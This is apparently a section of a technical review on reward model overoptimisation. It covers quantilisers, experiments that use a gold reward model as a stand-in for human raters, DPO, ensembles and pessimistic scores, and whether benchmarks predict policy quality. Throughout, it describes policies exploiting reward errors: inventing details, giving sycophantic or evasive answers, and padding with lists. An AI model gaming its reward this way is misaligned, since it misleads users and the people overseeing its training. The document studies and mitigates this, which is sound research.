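Suppose human programmers wipe a database once in every million tasks, and each wipe does 1,000 units of harm that the score ignores. Then k is 0.001, and a quantiliser with q = 1% does at most 0.1 units of this harm per task on average. If wiping the database earned the highest score, a maximiser would do it every time, causing 1,000 units of harm per task.

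This is a stronger restriction than a limit on K. A quantiliser with q = 1% has K = log(100) ≈ 4.6 and gives the one-in-a-million overrated answer at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same K could give that answer 38% of the time, because K averages over answers and can stay low even when one bad answer becomes far more common. The quantiliser limits the increase for every answer, and so does best-of-n, which can't return any answer more than n times as often as the starting policy does.

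Limiting harm doesn't ensure improvement. Kwa and colleagues also studied picking at random from answers that score above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value returns to its level without any selection as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

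The guarantee also depends on the score not omitting large benefits. Suppose it omits something worth −99 in the top-scoring 1% of actions and +1 in all the others. The omitted part averages zero under ordinary behaviour, so k is zero, yet a quantiliser with q = 1% loses 99 every time. Carey extends the guarantee to cases like this by subtracting c(1 − q)/q, where c is the largest possible omitted benefit. Here the subtracted amount is 1 × 0.99/0.01 = 99. If omitted benefits and costs are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either imitation or full maximisation gives the best guarantee, and a quantiliser gives the second-best.

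Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games where the score differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the aim was to travel and stay upright. Systems that maximised the score did badly at the real aim in all three games, and quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximated true quantilisers and learned from a limited number of examples.

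For a language model, drawing 1,000 answers and choosing at random among the ten that score highest comes close to a quantiliser with q = 1%. Doing this for every prompt takes a lot of compute. Training a model to behave this way without the repeated sampling is harder, and a reply to a reader in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

Quantilisers work best against harms that are rare in ordinary behaviour, but many judgement errors are common. In the antibiotics example, 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, and these score highest. A quantiliser with q = 20% would therefore agree every time, and the average true value would fall from 0.8 to 0.

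## Experiments that optimise against an artificial ground truth

The proofs don't show how large a reward model's errors are in practice, or whether policies learn to exploit them in ordinary training. Researchers could ask people to judge a policy's answers at every stage of training, but the differences between stages are often small, so this would take many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022), the first systematic study of overoptimisation, replaced the human judges with another reward model.

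### A reward model that plays the rater

The experiment has four steps:

1. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model marks whichever it scores higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
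3. The researchers train smaller proxy reward models on these comparisons. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise the policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and the gold model scores the answers that result.

The gold model can judge thousands of answers cheaply at any point.

One question in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked out:

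| Answers drawn (n) | Subject of the highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For a single question, the proxy score never falls as n grows, but the gold score goes up and down irregularly. Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve.

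### How the gold score rises and falls

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence K, and R the average gain in gold score over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

$$\text{Best-of-}n:\quad R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner.

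The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b. Because K is the square of d, this happens at four times the K of the peak. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (K = 6.25) and returns to zero when d = 5 (K = 25).

For best-of-n, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, and at n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00. The same illustrative coefficients give:

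| Answers drawn (n) | K | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n overoptimises slowly. The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Drawing 60,000 instead of 1,000 loses only 7% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

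The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b, which is e ≈ 2.7 times the peak's value of d and 7.4 times its value of K. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at K ≈ 20 and the gain disappears at K ≈ 148. The formula cannot be right for very small K, because it implies an infinite slope at zero.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. Some changes to a policy, such as certain shifts in wording, increase K without affecting either reward model's score. A safe value of K for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

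### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak from K = 6.25 to K = 25. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those in its training data, and part of the gap between early gains on the proxy and on the gold model to noise (the regressional effect).

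More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons worked much better.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same K, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is somewhat surprising, because a stronger policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

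The KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. This suggests that a penalty can stop training before the gold score falls, but can't raise its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

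They also calculated, without running the experiment, what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same a and b. Each round gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is d(a − b log d) + b·d·log k. The last term is the benefit of retraining, which comes entirely from the part of the curve that b controls. Retraining does not recover the gains lost to noise. Later work by Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds do reduce overoptimisation, with a smaller benefit each time.

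### The same pattern in newer training methods

Since 2022, many developers have stopped training a separate reward model. The exact solution to RLHF turns scores into a policy. It can also be inverted, so any policy implies a score for each answer of log(new probability ÷ starting probability)/t, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

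Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this doesn't avoid the problem. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As K grew, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

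Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in K. Gao's other formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either. GPT-4's judgements are also harder to interpret than a gold reward model's scores. GPT-4 did not supply the training comparisons, so part of the decline could reflect differences between its judgements and the raters'.

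A small example from the paper shows how a policy can go wrong even without a separate reward model to exploit. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. The training loss is lowest when the implied scores of A and B are equal, whatever the score of C. If the starting policy gave A and B equally often, a policy that nearly always gives C can therefore fit the data as well as one that gives A and B half the time each.

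Scores based on checklists can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder set until about step 240, when its gold score reached 31.2%. By step 600 its proxy score had climbed to 72%, but its gold score had fallen. The gold score of a policy trained on science questions fell 22 points from its peak.

A fall in the gold score is not inevitable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The proxy score kept rising for 600 steps, while the gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. By the end, 41–66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty,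 which fits the idea that a penalty works like early stopping. In a single run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further from its peak than it did with stronger penalties.

A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained two proxies on comparisons from the same pool, one built on the language model Qwen and the other on Llama. Both predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. The researchers then asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, and also asked them ordinary factual questions:

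| Policy | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before optimisation | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before optimisation | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, so its policies made things up even more often than before. The Llama proxy gave high scores to responses that looked diligent, and its policies explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

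In the same study, both proxies gave roughly equal scores to sycophantic answers, which adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and to answers that didn't adopt it. The gold model scored the sycophantic answers 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Its standard was therefore sound, and the proxies failed to learn it because of fit error, probably because the training prompts rarely contained false premises. Optimisation left the policies about as sycophantic as before, since neither proxy rewarded agreement.

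### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons.

Their theory treats the true value of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. They prove that no training method can gain more than:

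$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

This combines two limits. One is that a policy can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K) when true values are normally distributed.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the values are independent, the comparisons give no information about the other answers, so the best guess is that those are average. Even someone who read the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of the 2pM answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N.

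Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises log M from 6.9 to 13.8. If data is the limit, the gain grows by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.4. Doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. These figures ignore p. If only 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, the bound rises by a factor of about 1.8 from a thousand comparisons to a million. The theory also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in proportion to log M, so this thousandfold increase in data justifies only about twice the K.

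Real answers are not independent, and reward models are useful because they generalise to answers that nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the law on real models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so more data meant more prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that optimisation reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

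The table gives the fit of four formulas as R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each accounts for. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold score.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
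| 4 billion, clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

(The last row is for exponential reweighting of sampled answers, and the others are for best-of-n.) The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well. The two fit about equally for the smallest proxy, though √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin for the larger proxies with clean labels. The difference matters for anyone planning to collect data, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the gain under log M. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so the theory predicts the factor of 1.4 but the experiment did not measure it.

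Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the starting policy had generated, which kept K to about 8. It is unknown whether the law holds when reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point.

Their upper bound levels off as K increases but never falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each answer its expected value given the data, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score. Optimising that proxy harder is useless but does no damage. Real proxies are overoptimised because they give some unfamiliar answers very high scores. This suggests lowering the reward model's scores wherever they are likely to be unreliable.

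### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

One way to detect when a reward model is guessing is to train several and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose all five models score answer A at 2, but score answer B at 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

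| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.2 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 0.32 |

The mean picks B on the strength of one enthusiastic model. The two pessimistic rules pick A.

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

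Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. They built some ensembles from models that differed only in the last stage of training, as Coste's did, and others from models pretrained separately. A larger reward model scored the results. In a best-of-n test on summaries, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was least common with separately pretrained ensembles, but it still occurred.

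The remaining failures were errors that every member of the ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in one training set were lists, but after optimisation against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual consistency, they became short and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers but extrapolate in the same direction far from their training data, where disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

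Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members share. If five reward models all overrate agreeing answers by 1.5, their scores are the same as if agreeing answers were worth 1.5 more, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two cases apart. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges on the one that the biased average favours.

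Partly shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If J models have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the average error is this fraction of a single model's:

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, about the same reduction as 1.7 independent models would give. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50%.

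Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. They used the average of all five scores to choose among 32 attempts by a very weak language model, and the chosen answer was correct 10% of the time. Using five models instead of one raised this rate by 2.8 percentage points on average. None of the pessimistic or weighted rules did detectably better than the plain average. With 120 problems and so few correct attempts, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

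The choice of rule may be less fundamental than it looks. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste's rules are special or approximate cases of one formula. In a simple form with a caution parameter c, the combined score is:

$$-\frac{1}{c}\log\big(\text{average of } e^{-c\,\times\,\text{score}}\big)$$

When c is close to zero, this is the mean, and for small c it is roughly the mean minus c/2 times the variance. As c grows, it approaches the lowest score. At c = 1, answer B above would get about 1.4.

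Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts from the reward a separate estimate of how unfamiliar an answer is, which works only if the estimate is small for ordinary good answers and large for strange ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average, over the starting policy's answers, of (new probability ÷ starting probability − 1)². Squaring the ratio heavily penalises multiplying the probability of a rare answer.

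For example, a quantiliser with q = 1% has the same K as the policy that gives the one-in-a-million overrated answer 38% of the time, but the quantiliser's chi-squared divergence is about 50 and the other policy's is about 72,000. The best policy under this penalty weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so one enormous score has much less influence than under exponential weighting.

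In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained first on a fixed set of comparisons and then on their own answers. The paper reports that policies trained more conservatively in the first stage, meaning they stayed closer to the starting policy, exploited the reward model more in the second.

An alternative is to check some answers against the gold score during training. Wang and colleagues did this for a random sample of answers, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty where the proxy score had been far too high. The policy's win rate was about 4 points higher when they checked 20% of answers with mild penalties than when they checked 2% with penalties ten times as large. Rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than no checks, and choosing suspicious answers to check worked no better per check than choosing at random. Outside an experiment there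 is no gold score, so a developer would need people who judge answers more carefully than the original raters did.

### Errors that the gold score cannot reveal

The gold model in the riddle experiment scored the pothole above the sponge, although a sponge is the usual answer. The gold score is correct by definition within the experiment, so a proxy that scored the sponge higher would have counted as less accurate.

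The design therefore measures fit error and cannot detect judgement error. Gao, Coste and their colleagues used gold models trained on human comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons preferred answers that agreed with them, the gold model may have learned to score agreement highly. A better proxy would then reproduce this bias more closely, and the extra flattery would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend.

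Adding noise to the labels doesn't reproduce errors like those in the antibiotics example, where raters err in the same direction every time. The 25% of labels that Coste and colleagues flipped were wrong in random directions, as were the noisy labels in the tests by Aouad and colleagues, and such errors largely cancel as data accumulates. The design also can't represent an unsettled preference, because the gold model gives a particular answer the same score every time.

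The experiments may understate fit error, because a small reward model can probably imitate a larger one more easily than it can imitate people. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies twice, once with a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and once with a general language model that had not been trained on them. The evaluation with the general model showed more overoptimisation. But both evaluators were language models, so neither evaluation would have revealed a flawed preference that both models shared with the proxies. Detecting one requires evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as the correct total of a restaurant bill.

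## Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy it trains

Running a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model through RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. Training a policy on that reward model and then testing the policy takes far more computation. Developers therefore tend to compare reward models by accuracy, hoping the most accurate one will train the best policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulation to test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy it trains. They made ten versions of one reward model by flipping different shares of its training labels, and used each version in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gain in gold score its policy achieved. The rank correlation (1 if the two orderings match, about 0 if they are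 unrelated) was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to better predict how good a policy a reward model will train. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, because a benchmark that reuses questions from the tests developers later give their policies may look more predictive than it is. They also tried to prevent reward models from finding the right answer through shortcuts. In the domain on precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so general quality doesn't reveal which one follows the instruction. In another domain, the wrong answers are fluent replies to a slightly different question.

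The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average test scores. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the benchmark's task of picking the best of four answers is much like picking the best of 16. They used a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger ones were right so often that the choice of reward model mattered less.

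They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before training, this policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-n result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the policy's own model family | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three deliberately bad ones from the same family | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
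| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Among the nine good reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had hardly any effect on the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-n results, yet they barely improved the policy. The one that scored 72.6 raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5.

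Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, so even sharing a base model was not enough to prevent the gap, and weakening the KL penalty didn't close it. Other benchmarks would have misled developers in the same way, since their scores for these 17 reward models correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 or higher. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the high-scoring model directly.

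The reinforcement learning figures are for each policy's best checkpoint, so two reward models could look equally good in the table even if one led to overoptimisation much sooner.

### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers. Best-of-n also depends only on the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one to use with it. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the differences as well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these by the reward variance, which for a given prompt and policy is:

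$$\text{average of } (\text{score} - \text{average score})^2$$

Both averages are over the answers the policy gives. Answers that it almost never gives therefore contribute very little, unless their scores are extreme.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the policy has three possible answers:

| Answer | True value | Starting probability | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
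|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1 | 10% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Right but wordy | 0.9 | 30% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.1 |

Reward model 1 orders all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 gets only one pair right, because it scores the wrong answer above the clear one and the wordy answer above both. But its reward variance is 0.176, compared with 0.000045 for reward model 1.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Training changes the weight at a rate equal to:

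$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its score} - \text{the policy's average score})$$

When all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. Here the average true value starts at 0.37 and at first rises about 63 times as fast under the inaccurate reward model as under the accurate one.

With enough training and no KL penalty, the accurate reward model would lead to a policy that always gives the clear answer, worth 1, while the inaccurate one would lead to a policy that always gives the wordy answer, worth 0.9. The accurate model falls short only because the policy learns slowly from it, which matters because developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts.

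Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies the minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the proxy and the gold reward. They also prove that, for policies of the simple kind above, a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

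Multiplying reward model 1's scores by 50 would nearly remove the difference in the egg example. Developers often put scores on a common scale for this reason, and Razin and colleagues did so in their experiments. Even then, the variance can be low if a reward model uses most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the policy would never write.

For the main experiment, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They added a sixth by taking the gold model and squeezing its scores together without changing their order. Each was then used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

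| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from very few reward models, and one of them was perfectly accurate but designed to train the policy slowly. They therefore don't mean that accuracy is bad for a policy. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the reward models chosen.

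In the first couple of passes, training on some of the proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself, which had a lower reward variance than any of the five proxies. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold model, and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence.

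A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have high variance, however. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies. The theory predicts this, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely answers but similar rewards to another's. That could help explain the poor results of the Llama-based models in Malik's experiment, though the published figures don't include the variances needed to check.

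### Errors that don't matter, and some that help

The same rule for the weights shows why reward errors differ in their effects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that if a bad answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training generally pushes its probability down anyway. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, at least for a limited amount of training. (With enough optimisation even a one-in-a-million error can take over, as the proofs about average error showed.)

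Their more surprising result is that a reward model can help the policy by underrating a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and the rest are worth −1. The average is −0.44. If the reward model scores every answer correctly, each answer's weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its score and the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as fast. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy would move directly to the best one.

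Shang and colleagues used this to adjust how accuracy is measured. Their version ignores a wrong ordering if all the worse answers still score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

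### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) uses these explanations to look for correct verdicts justified by bad reasons. In its example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer uses bullet points.

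The mistake doesn't lower the reward model's accuracy on that pair. If the sympathetic answers in a test set usually have bullet points, a reward model that relies on bullet points will be accurate on the test set as a whole. But optimising against it can then produce answers with bullet points and no sympathy, just as it can produce longer answers with no more information.

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than 0.6 points on three benchmarks. A policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving on outside tests. The policy trained on RRM-32B's verdicts earned steadily more reward while its test results collapsed. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. They found bad reasons behind 37–62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, depending on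 the benchmark, and 20–40% of Qwen3-14B's.

They then defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right, and compared it with ordinary label accuracy:

| Benchmark | Correlation of label accuracy with policy results | Correlation of fidelity score with policy results |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

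These correlations are based on very few reward models, several of which the researchers had trained themselves. The paper lists full policy results for six of them, but not for RRM-32B. The correlations over those six are 0.65–0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81–0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlations, but much of the large gap between the two measures comes from RRM-32B.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a reward model's reasons matter. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded it only if the reason was right too, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with bad reasons fell to 29%. Policies trained with the second version averaged 61.7 on the outside tests, compared with 59.4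 for the first. The second version was also slightly more accurate, so its better reasons may not explain the whole difference. A written explanation also may not describe what produced the verdict, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations after being told which answer had won.

### Why the correlation is often weak

Some weak correlations come from comparing reward models that are too similar. In Lai's study, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied by less than four points, so small differences in anything else could change the order of the policies. In Malik's results, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result is 0.88 across all 12 reward models in the first two rows of the table, but −0.26 without the three bad ones. The remaining nine still cover a wide range of scores, though, so the better explanation here is that accuracy stopped mattering once a reward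 model was good enough for this policy and these tests.

Small samples add to the problem. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one covers what a particular user cares about. The best reward model chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. To check whether the benchmark predicts policy results, they tested only six reward models on a policy with half a billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, which was better than two rival sets of personalised comparisons. Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor, but about a quarter of random orderings of six models would reach 0.37.

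Test pairs may also differ from the prompts and answers the reward model scores while the policy is being trained. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policy's performance markedly less well than accuracy on the prompts they used to train it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, rewriting more of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance. The evidence is more mixed on whether the test answers should come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to train policies badly and cause overoptimisation. Yet Wen and colleagues got no consistent improvement from testing on answers by the model they were optimising. Even when a test uses the policy's own answers, they come from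 the start of training, and the policy's answers change as it trains.

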